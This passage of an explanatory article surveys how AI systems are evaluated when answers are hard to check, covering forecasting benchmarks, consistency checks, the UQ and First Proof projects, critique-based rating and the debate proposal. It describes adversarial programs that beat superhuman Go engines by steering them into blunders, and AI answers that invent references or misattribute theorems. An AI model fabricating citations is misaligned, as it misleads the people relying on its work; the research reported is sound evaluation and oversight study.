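ForecastBench, a project of the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, uses this score to compare AI systems with people. Every two weeks it gives the systems 500 yes-or-no questions. A program generates half of them from public data. One question from September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later. The other half, called "market questions", come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where people bet on events or submit forecasts. They include questions about one-off events, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The main human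 baseline is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests.

### AI systems and superforecasters

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model. It projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

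It seems to have happened a little sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose results could no longer be distinguished from those of the superforecasters. Cassi's system, which led the list, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgement, because programs have an obvious advantage on questions that depend on looking up data and calculating how often something has happened before.

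The superforecasters in this comparison answered one set of questions in July 2024. Current systems answer different ones, so the benchmark has to estimate how hard each question was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems were being compared with human forecasts made two years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

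On market questions, forecasters see a recent market price, which is already a good forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) used 423,396 forecasts to calculate how well copying the price scores. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to an index on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. In August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Someone who repeated the price would have scored 70.9, and three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better.

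ForecastBench also runs its own test models with and without the market price. They typically scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is little better than answering 50% every time would earn. A model can therefore score well on market questions mostly by relying on other people's forecasts. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed much sign of improving on the price.

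A contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the old baseline by having people and AI systems compete in the same season. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot.

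In another Metaculus contest, the summer's Metaculus Cup, a bot was in first place and a person in second on 20 August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. "Equal" fits the Metaculus and ForecastBench comparisons with teams of experts better than "beat", but either claim would have been surprising at the start of the year.

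### Slow answers, few events and leaks

No one can score a forecast about 2030 until then. ForecastBench has many questions that close within weeks, but it still waits 50 days before ranking a new system on its main leaderboard, because earlier results are too unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-5 first took part at the end of August 2025 and could not appear there until 20 October. At the present pace of AI development, a system may have a successor before anyone knows how well it forecasts.

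A test can also provide less evidence than its number of questions suggests. Suppose it asks whether each of fifty companies' shares will rise this month. A market crash would settle nearly all fifty questions at once, and a forecaster who happened to be pessimistic would appear highly skilled. The human baseline on market questions rests on only 57 resolved questions. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters improved on the market's Brier score by 0.017 on these questions, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035. The true advantage could be twice the estimate or almost nothing, and the interval would be wider if several of the questions depended on the same events.

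When two forecasters are statistically indistinguishable, they may be equally good, or the test may be too small to separate them.

Testers can get results faster by asking the system to forecast events that have already happened as if it didn't know the outcomes. But its training data may include the outcome, or a search may return an article that someone updated after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, a review of such claims, discusses a system called AIA Forecaster that scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results.

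Even a few leaks could account for the lead, which is only 0.003. If leaks gave away the answers to 3% of the questions, and the system would otherwise have scored about 0.11 on those, its average would fall by 0.0033, more than the whole lead. A system that reads many search results per question could easily come across leaks for 3% of the questions. The developers also tried their system on 64 markets whose outcomes were still unknown, but these were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

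### Finding mistakes without an answer

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain has made an error, whether or not it rains, because the two probabilities add up to 120% instead of 100%. If the true chance of rain is 60%, both forecasts are off by 10 points. If it is anything else, at least one is off by more.

The Brier score leads to the same conclusion. The table compares the total score for the contradictory pair of forecasts with the total for a corrected pair of 60% and 40%.

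| Weather | 70% rain, 50% no rain | 60% rain, 40% no rain |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| It stays dry | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The corrected forecasts do better in both cases, so a tester can recommend the change without knowing anything about the weather. The contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one.

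Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method for testing systems whose answers people cannot judge. The tester picks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers themselves. If the system's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong. A single contradiction shows that the system is inconsistent, but proving that it never contradicts itself is usually impractical.

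### Contradictions in chess

Fluri and colleagues first tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. Leela scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw.

Even a beginner knows that certain chess positions must have the same value. If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who should win. Swapping White's and Black's positions changes only the colours. Without pawns or castling, turning or reflecting the board doesn't change the value either, because the other pieces move the same way in every direction. The fourth check is that if Leela's recommended move is really the best one, playing it should leave the engine's assessment about the same.

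For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 positions from a database of games. They also randomly generated 200,000 positions without pawns, because these are rare in serious play. The table shows how often Leela's two assessments of equivalent positions differed by more than a given amount.

| Change to the position | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
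| Turning or reflecting a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela changed its assessment by more than half the distance between a draw and a win on only 0.09% of the 200,000 boards, but that is still 180 large contradictions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move was made, Leela put the chance at zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

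More computing reduces failures only gradually. When Leela examined eight times as many positions before each assessment, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Deliberately searching for failures found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling did. Stockfish, another superhuman engine with a different design, had the same kinds of failures.

### Contradictions in forecasts

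Fluri and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 versions. They used four checks:

- Negation: the chances that an event will and will not happen must add up to 100%.
- Paraphrasing: the same question in different words should get the same answer.
- Change over time: some quantities can only move in one direction. The number of people who have ever climbed Everest cannot fall, and the men's 100-metre world record cannot get slower.
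- Bayes' rule: the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A must equal the chance of B multiplied by the chance of A given B, since both products are the chance that A and B both happen.

Each check scores violations from 0 to 1, and Fluri and colleagues counted any score above 0.2 as strong. The rain forecasts would score exactly 0.2, just short of a strong violation. The last column of the table comes from a further experiment, in which they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. They didn't repeat the check on change over time.

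| Share of strong violations | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent than its predecessor except on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complicated checks may continue to expose mistakes as models improve, but the scoring explains part of the difference. For Bayes' rule, they took the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of more than 0.04 counts as a strong violation. On the negation check, the gap must exceed 0.2.

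The last column is more worrying because the instruction nearly eliminated contradictions between opposite questions but did not help with the other two checks, where the slight increases could be due to chance. A system trained to pass a known list of checks may still contradict itself elsewhere.

The method is most useful when no later event will reveal the right answer. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, and again after altering their criminal records. In 78 cases the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

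Simple contradictions have become less common since then. De Neufville says AI forecasters now give probabilities that add up to 100%. Conditional forecasts, which the Bayes check used, are still an open question, and Alexander puts them first on his list of things for researchers to test. One such forecast might estimate how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, the forecast can't be scored, and even if they win, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Consistency is one of the few things a tester can check in such cases.

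### Why a consistent system can still be wrong

A chess engine that called every position a draw would pass all four chess checks. A forecaster who answered 50% to every question would pass the checks for negation, paraphrasing and Bayes' rule, and would have a Brier score of 0.25. Real systems are not this crude, but they can apply a learned error just as consistently. If a model greatly overestimates the risk of war, its forecasts for war, peace, oil prices and defence spending may be consistent with one another but all wrong.

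Passing the checks is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. Their view that failure shows a model's forecasts are "inherently untrustworthy" is less convincing. A contradiction shows that the model made a mistake, and its size gives some idea of how bad the mistake is, but a system that occasionally contradicts itself may still be the best one available. Leela contradicts itself and still beats every human player. Fluri and colleagues also didn't ask people the same questions, and people might well have contradicted themselves more often than GPT-4 did.

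### Ratings, and the defeat of a superhuman Go program

In a game, two systems can be compared without judging any of their moves, because the rules determine who has won. Chess players and programs receive ratings based on their results. Under the widely used Elo system, a form of the Bradley–Terry model for turning the results of pairings into strengths, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score an average of

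$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points corresponds to 76% and a lead of 400 to 91%. Ratings can rise far beyond the human range, since a program that beats the best people can serve as the opponent for a stronger program, and so on.

The formula describes each player with a single number, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found an exception in the board game Go. They trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human.

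These opponents don't play Go well, but they beat KataGo by leading it into positions where it makes serious blunders. In the Elo formula, a 97% score means a lead of about 600 points, which would wrongly rank them as by far the best Go players in the world. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and beat the programs consistently without a computer's help. When Wang and colleagues tested versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack, the underlying weakness remained.

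Ordinary games had not revealed this weakness, because opponents who are trying to play well rarely create the positions in which KataGo fails. A rating summarises results only against the opponents a program has met. KataGo is still superhuman in the sense that it beats the best human players in normal games, but the stronger claim that no human can beat it was false even before anyone discovered the trick.

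Anyone who calls an AI system superhuman should therefore say which cases the claim covers. Average performance on ordinary cases often matters most. A biologist using AlphaFold faces no adversary, so they can reasonably rely on its record with similar proteins, while checking the most important results. But a bank's fraud detector faces criminals who will try thousands of payments until one gets through. A rare weakness that they can find and exploit repeatedly could matter more than the detector's average score.

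## Unanswered questions from the web, screened by AI models and judged by volunteers

Many questions have answers that no program can check and no later event will reveal. Someone trying to identify a science fiction novel from a half-remembered plot, or stuck on a point in algebra, can only ask people who might know. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, holds millions of questions that nobody has answered. Researchers at Stanford and other universities turned 500 of them into a benchmark called UQ, short for "Unsolved Questions". AI models screen proposed answers, and volunteers judge the ones that pass. In a project called First Proof, a group of mathematicians instead asked questions whose answers they knew but had kept secret, and specialists judged the results.

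### From three million questions to 500

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks are hard or realistic but rarely both. Exam questions can be very hard, but their writers already know the answers. Questions from ordinary users reflect what people want to know, but most are easy. A question that has gone unanswered for years on a busy site is probably hard, and an answer would be useful to whoever asked it. One question in UQ asks for the largest volume a polyhedron can have if its edge lengths add up to 1.

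The makers started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites and reduced them in three stages:

- Fixed rules left 33,916. A question had to be at least two years old and have no answers at all, not even a poor one. It also needed a minimum number of views and votes, which depended on the site.
- AI models cut these to 7,685. GPT-4o tried to answer each question, and o4-mini then assessed the question and the attempt three times. It had to find the question clear, objective and solvable in principle every time. On average, it also had to give GPT-4o's answer at most a 40% chance of being right and an expert at most a 70% chance of solving the problem.
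- People chose the final 500. Reviewers with PhD-level training looked at the questions alongside attempts by three other models and removed duplicates and trivial questions. For many sites they simply took the top-ranked ones.

These filters do not guarantee that a question is hard. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may be unanswered only because few knowledgeable people saw them, and that a model with web search might answer those quickly. The second stage also relies on o4-mini to distinguish hard questions from badly posed ones without reference answers.

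### How the validators work

Nie and colleagues call their AI screens "validators". A validator's job is to reject wrong answers, so that people have fewer to read, and a pass does not establish that an answer is right. The standard validator uses OpenAI's o3 model to make three checks in order:

1. The model infers from the answer what the question must have been, then compares this with the real question. An answer that solves an easier problem should fail.
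2. It looks for factual, arithmetical and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

A model may give a different verdict when asked again, so the validator runs each check three times and rejects the answer if any verdict is negative. Nie and colleagues also tried majority votes, single checks and panels of several models.

The researchers compared these designs on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which have known answers. Five models answered the questions, and the validators judged those answers without access to the answer key. The key contains many errors, so some validators will have been marked wrong for accepting a correct answer. The validators performed about as well on a further 30 Stack Exchange questions that had accepted answers.

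The approach depends on models being better at judging answers than at producing them. On questions from the exam, o3 answered about 20% correctly, but 65% of its verdicts on other models' answers were right. The gap was wider for more capable models. The two percentages are hard to compare, though, because a validator chooses between only two verdicts and most of the answers were wrong. A validator that rejected every answer would have been right about 80% of the time.

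Precision and recall are more useful measures. Precision is the share of passed answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that pass. The table gives both as percentages for some of the designs.

| Validator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked once | 21.6 | 13.3 | 90.8 |
| o3, asked once | 58.1 | 20.7 | 78.5 |
| o3, three checks, three times each | 81.7 | 31.0 | 34.4 |
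| o3, three checks, five times each | 81.5 | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three checks, three times each | 85.4 | 40.0 | 24.6 |

Claude passed nearly every answer. The last validator in the table had the highest precision, but going by its figures, it passed 16 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, and rejected 49 correct ones. Making a validator stricter did not reliably raise its precision, since o3 was less precise with five repetitions than with three.

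### Why most answers that pass are wrong

The combined validator rejected about 94% of the wrong answers, but most of the answers it passed were wrong, because only 13% of all the answers were correct.

Suppose AI models answer 1,000 very hard questions and get 20 right. A screen that correctly classifies 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones would pass 18 of the 20 right answers and 98 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 18 of the 116 answers that passed, or about 16%, would be right. If the models had answered 500 questions correctly, the same screen would have passed 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so 90% of the answers that passed would have been right.

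In general, if $b$ is the share of answers that are right, $r$ the share of right answers that pass, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that pass, the precision is

$$\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}$$

The standard o3 validator passes about 34% of right answers ($r$) and about 11% of wrong ones ($f$), so a right answer is about three times as likely to pass. At these rates, its precision is 31% when 13% of the answers are right, but only about 6% when 2% are.

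A second screen would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In the example, about 16 right answers and 10 wrong ones would then pass both. But AI judges often make the same mistakes, so a second one usually helps less than this.

### What people confirmed

When eight models attempted the 500 questions in UQ, the standard validator passed 75 of o3-pro's answers (15%), 25 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and none of GPT-4o's. For 144 questions, at least one answer passed. People were able to check 91 of these questions and confirmed correct answers to 10, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the validator couldn't easily detect because it did not search the web.

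The confirmed share, 11%, may underestimate the share of correct answers among all 144. Showing that an answer is wrong is often easier than showing that it is right, so the unchecked answers could include a higher proportion of correct ones.

The validators' pass rates can't replace human review. When Nie and colleagues used six different validators to rank five models on the questions with known answers, four of the five models ranked first under at least one validator.

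People can post reviews on UQ's website, and the makers invited the original askers to judge answers to their own questions. The site's leaderboard lists nine models and shows 10 solved questions, the same number as in September 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 has the most passes, 88, but no confirmed answers. The site's only news item announces the paper's release in August 2025. Much stronger models have come out since then, so the total probably reflects how little checking people have done more than what AI can now answer.

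### First Proof: questions with secret answers

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They also posted encrypted proofs, to put the answers on record without revealing them, and released the proofs about a week later. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that they chose questions whose answers had never appeared online or in a talk, so that a system would have to solve them instead of looking them up. Each proof was about five pages or shorter.

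CASP also hides its answers, but a program can score a predicted protein structure by measuring its distance from the hidden one. An expert has to read each proof written in ordinary prose, because a theorem may have several quite different proofs and a program can't mark one by comparing it with the author's.

Public models produced correct proofs for only two questions in the organisers' own trials, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof of one of them already existed. An archived copy of the author's website contained a sketch of the proof for another question, but the models still failed to complete it.

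Anyone could take part, and companies, researchers and amateurs all posted attempts. OpenAI tried all ten questions with an unreleased model and at first believed six of its proofs were probably correct. It lowered this to at least five in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), after other mathematicians examined the proof for problem 2. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a majority of assessors accepted six proofs by Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia.

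It was unclear how much of this the AI systems had done alone. The rules barred mathematical help from people, but OpenAI's staff had sometimes suggested that the model return to a promising strategy or, after hearing from experts, asked it to expand a proof. For some problems they had also picked the best of several attempts. Nobody formally graded the submissions, and the organisers found some almost impossible to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

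### How the referees judged the second round

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round, held in June under tighter rules. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, gave them no human help, and allowed only publicly available models. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself. The other three were harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times to draft and check a proof.

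Thirty specialists, three for each problem, agreed to act as referees. Two or three of them read each proof, seeing animal names such as Ocelot and Badger in place of the systems' names. They could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Only "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" counted as a pass. Fixing a gap counted as a minor revision if the referees judged that a mathematician in the field could be trusted to do it without anyone reviewing the correction.

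Seventeen of the 39 proofs passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof. No system solved all seven. ProofCouncil, a harness from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, solved six, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five. Several public models had already failed all ten problems in half-hour trials, so the set was probably harder for AI than an ordinary sample of such questions.

The referees caught mistakes that would be easy to miss. For problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. In problem 5, ChatGPT treated a result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere, an error that Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would find hard to isolate. ProofCouncil's answer to the same problem was correct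 and established a slightly stronger result, but a grader who only looked for the authors' method would have marked it wrong because it used a different one.

Referees did not always agree. One called ProofCouncil's proof for problem 1 essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions. On problem 8, they debated whether to reject its proof or ask for major revisions, because the proof relied on a supposedly known fact that isn't in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time trying to prove it, but the editors rejected the proof. Neither disagreement affected whether a proof passed.

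### A third round, with a penalty for wrong proofs

The third round, in October, allowed problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty reviewers met for two days to grade the anonymised answers. For the first time, a wrong proof could score below zero, while declining to answer scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the scoring therefore accounts for the effort of reading a wrong proof.

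First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888 in computing costs, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Each problem had at least one correct solution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reported the results for the other three systems. MerLean, another harness built on OpenAI's models, solved four. Anthropic's Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize, built on the downloadable Chinese model Kimi K3, solved none.

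Siege declined to answer five problems, which left the referees with five fewer answers to read, but two of the five answers it submitted were wrong. GPT-6 Astra answered more problems correctly, and a higher share of its submissions were right, so declining to answer does not make up for being unable to solve a problem.

ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model both did better than in June, but the problems and scoring had changed, and ten problems are too few for a precise estimate of their success rates. If the ten are a random sample of similar problems, a score of seven is compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. The next round is due in January 2027.

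### The shortage of expert time

Both projects have more answers than experts can easily check. In the second round of First Proof, 30 referees met for two days to judge 39 proofs, or about a day and a half of expert time for each. At that rate, checking one answer to each of the 144 UQ questions with a passing answer would take around 220 days of expert time. Many of UQ's answers would take less time, but its questions cover dozens of fields, and each answer needs a reviewer who knows the relevant field.

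First Proof offers its referees modest research funding, and having colleagues present helps them finish in days. UQ relies on curiosity and public credit to motivate its volunteers. A volunteer can easily point out an invented reference, but has little reason to spend a week confirming a long proof for someone else's question.

Writing questions with secret answers also takes expert time. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician produces only a few suitable questions a year, and each set can be used only once because publishing the solutions reveals the answers. UQ has thousands of candidate questions in reserve, and each stays usable until someone solves it.

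First Proof's organisers know that every problem has a solution of limited length, so they can attribute a failure to the system. Each problem's author can also tell the editors where the difficulty lies. But the test can only include problems that people have already solved. A correct answer to a UQ question might be new to everyone, but when every model fails, nobody knows whether the question has an answer.

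AI screening should save more expert time as systems improve. If 70% of answers were right, as GPT-6 Astra's were in October, and the o3 validator performed as it did on Humanity's Last Exam, about 88% of the answers that passed would be right. But the validator would still reject about two-thirds of the correct answers, and the share of right answers may remain far below 70% on questions that no one has solved.

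## AI models that criticise each other, with people judging single objections

First Proof's referees had to read every proof in full. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a method from Marro and colleagues, AI models write the questions, answer them and look for mistakes in one another's answers. A person only has to judge whether a single alleged mistake is real. Marro and colleagues compare this to a courtroom, because an answer stands unless a challenger shows that it is wrong.

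### Witnesses of error

The method depends on specific evidence of an error, such as a counterexample, which a judge can check by reading only the relevant part of the answer.

One answer in the experiment was about the eigenvalues of an operator, numbers that describe how much it stretches things in different directions. The answer squared the eigenvalues, added them up, took the square root and called the result the "trace norm". The critic objected that this formula gives the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. For eigenvalues of 3 and 4, the answer's formula gives 5, while the trace norm is 3 + 4 = 7. Anyone who knows the two definitions can confirm the objection without reading the rest of the answer.

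A critic can make three kinds of allegation:

- Incorrectness: the answer contains a particular error, such as a false step or a claim with a counterexample.
- Obscurity: the answer skips or garbles something essential, so nobody can check it with reasonable effort.
- Ill-posedness: the question itself is ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

Marro and colleagues call an answer "critique-resilient", and count it as correct, if no critic makes a valid allegation that it is incorrect or obscure. Whether an answer qualifies depends on the critics, the judge and the time the judge has. A better critic next year may find a fault in an answer that no model can fault today. Marro and colleagues consider this an advantage, since testers can reuse the old questions with stronger critics.

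The method doesn't suit every subject. A weak essay may contain no single sentence that proves it weak, and a claim that something exists can be hard to refute if the answer doesn't identify it.

### How a round works

1. One model writes a question and answers it. Every other model may attack the question or the answer, and a single upheld allegation removes the question. A model therefore can't win by asking something it is unable to answer itself.
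2. A second model answers the question. If it gives up, it loses.
3. The questioner either accepts the answer, in which case the second model wins, or alleges a fault.
4. The two models argue about the allegation for up to five turns each, and the remaining models vote on it. A unanimous vote is final. If the vote is split, a person decides.

Judges consider only the critic's objection. If a critic calls a proof circular when its real fault is a missing case, the judges have to reject the objection, and the faulty proof wins the round.

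### Turning verdicts into ratings

A win on a hard question should count for more than a win on an easy one, but no expert has labelled the questions by difficulty. Marro and colleagues infer the difficulty from the results, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that underlies chess ratings:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma(\beta-\alpha-\delta),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the model that answers, $\alpha$ is the strength of the model that wrote the question, and $\delta$ is how much harder this question is than the writer's others. If $\beta=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\delta=0.2$, then $\beta-\alpha-\delta$ is 0.3 and the chance of success is about 57%. If the same model writes an unusually hard question with $\delta=1.5$, the chance falls to 27%. A program finds the values that best fit all the results, mildly favouring values near zero.

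The number $\alpha$ combines two abilities, writing hard questions and finding faults in answers. Marro and colleagues wanted to rate them separately but found that the results don't allow it. When an answer survives, the question may have been easy or the critic may have missed a mistake, and the results look the same either way. A model can therefore earn a high $\beta$ partly because its critics are poor.

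### The experiment with eight models

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5, from 2022, to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale, all from late 2025. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, 352 in total. Each question had seven other models to answer it, which made 2,464 pairings of question and answering model. Removing faulty questions left 1,897. GPT-3.5 wrote a valid question in only 8 fields, even with five attempts at each.

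The questioners accepted 1,201 answers and alleged faults in 618. The other models unanimously upheld 566 of these allegations and rejected 10, and people decided 44. (These published figures add up to 620, not 618.) In the other 78 pairings, the second model gave no answer.

The human judges had master's degrees or PhDs in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including AI models. They spent about 90 hours judging 186 claims, most of them from trial runs and discarded questions. They averaged roughly half an hour per claim, far less than First Proof's referees needed for a proof, though these questions were easier.

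The four newest models received the highest ratings and GPT-3.5 the lowest. Marro and colleagues compared the ratings with the models' scores on three mathematics contests, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.85 for the 2025 AIME and 0.83 and 0.82 for the other two. Ratings calculated from some of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes on the rest, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome.

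The correlations are less impressive than they look, because the eight models fall into two groups. The four newest scored at least 81% on every contest, and the other four never scored above 28%. A ranking that put the strong group first but ordered the models randomly within each group would have an average correlation of 0.76. The experiment therefore shows that the method can tell strong models from weak ones, as ordinary tests can, but provides little evidence that it can rank the strongest models, which ordinary tests fail to do.

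The model-written questions may also have been too easy for that. Each of the four newest models answered 97% to 99% of them correctly, as judged by GPT-5.4, which served as the stand-in for the truth.

### How much the weak judges prove

The method is meant for people who judge systems more capable than themselves. Nobody could test this directly, so Marro and colleagues used weak models in place of the people. Each of the eight models served as the final judge in turn. GPT-3.5, which could answer only about 16% of the questions itself, was one of three that ranked the answerers exactly as the human judges did. The other five each swapped only one pair of adjacent answerers.

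However, people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 outcomes, or about 2%, as well as 17 separate claims about whether to admit a question. Replacing these people with any other judges could hardly have changed the ranking.

Marro and colleagues also compared verdicts on individual claims and found that all eight models, including the weak ones, consistently agreed with people. This is better evidence, but the judges often had an easy task, because they were instructed to rule for the critic if the answerer conceded the point. In the dispute about the trace norm, the answerer conceded, and five of the six model judges upheld the objection. The sixth, GPT-3.5, voted for the answerer while explaining that the objection was valid.

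The experiment also used only mathematics that humans understand. Claude's sample question asks for the singular points and the genus of the curve $y^3=x^5-x^4$, which a specialist can work out without help.

Other research suggests that weak models can be good judges of moderately difficult mathematics. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested models on competition-level proofs that people had graded. Small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than the best commercial ones, but up to 25% less consistent when asked to judge the same proof again. With prompts written to address the small models' weaknesses, one of them, Qwen3.5-35B, performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

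### Wrong answers that nobody faults

Answerers won 1,226 rounds, 1,201 of them because the questioner raised no objection, so no judge looked at those answers. Once a question has passed the first stage, only the model that wrote it criticises other models' answers, so only GPT-3.5 can object to answers to its own questions.

To estimate how many wrong answers survived, Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question. It found contradictions in 4.2% of the pairs, which means at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. For pairs from the four strongest models, the rate was at most 0.4%. But as with forecasts and chess positions, consistency doesn't prove correctness, because two strong models can make the same mistake.

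Marro and colleagues argue that catching errors is easier than avoiding them, citing GPT-5.4's high rate of agreement with the models' criticisms. That rate probably leaves out errors the critics missed. The paper also reports an F1 score for each model, a measure of accuracy that excludes cases in which neither the critic nor GPT-5.4 finds an error. If there were no such cases, an agreement rate of $a$ would correspond to an F1 score of $2a/(1+a)$. For GPT-3.5's agreement rate of 95.3%, this formula gives 97.6%, exactly the score in the paper, and the other seven models' scores match to within about 0.1 points. The comparison therefore seems to cover only cases in which a critic alleged an error. It shows that the allegations were usually sound, but not how many errors the critics missed.

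GPT-5.4 can be an unreliable judge of harder mathematics. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), GPT-5.4 checked whole research-level proofs without special guidance. It missed flawed statements in some proofs and reported nonexistent gaps in valid ones. It may well do better on the textbook-style questions that Marro and colleagues used, but a tester couldn't rely on it for questions beyond human ability.

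### The debate proposal of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of having AI systems argue before a weaker judge, as a way to train systems whose work is too complicated for people to assess. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each system is rewarded for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

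One of their examples shows how a debate can reduce a large question to something a judge can check. Suppose a system claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are really 25. Its opponent asks how many of them are below 50 and how many are above. The correct counts are 15 and 10, so to reach 26 the system has to give a false figure for at least one half. The opponent points to that half and asks the system to divide it again, and after at most seven divisions they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add the figures and check whether that number is prime. For the primes below a trillion, 40 divisions are enough.

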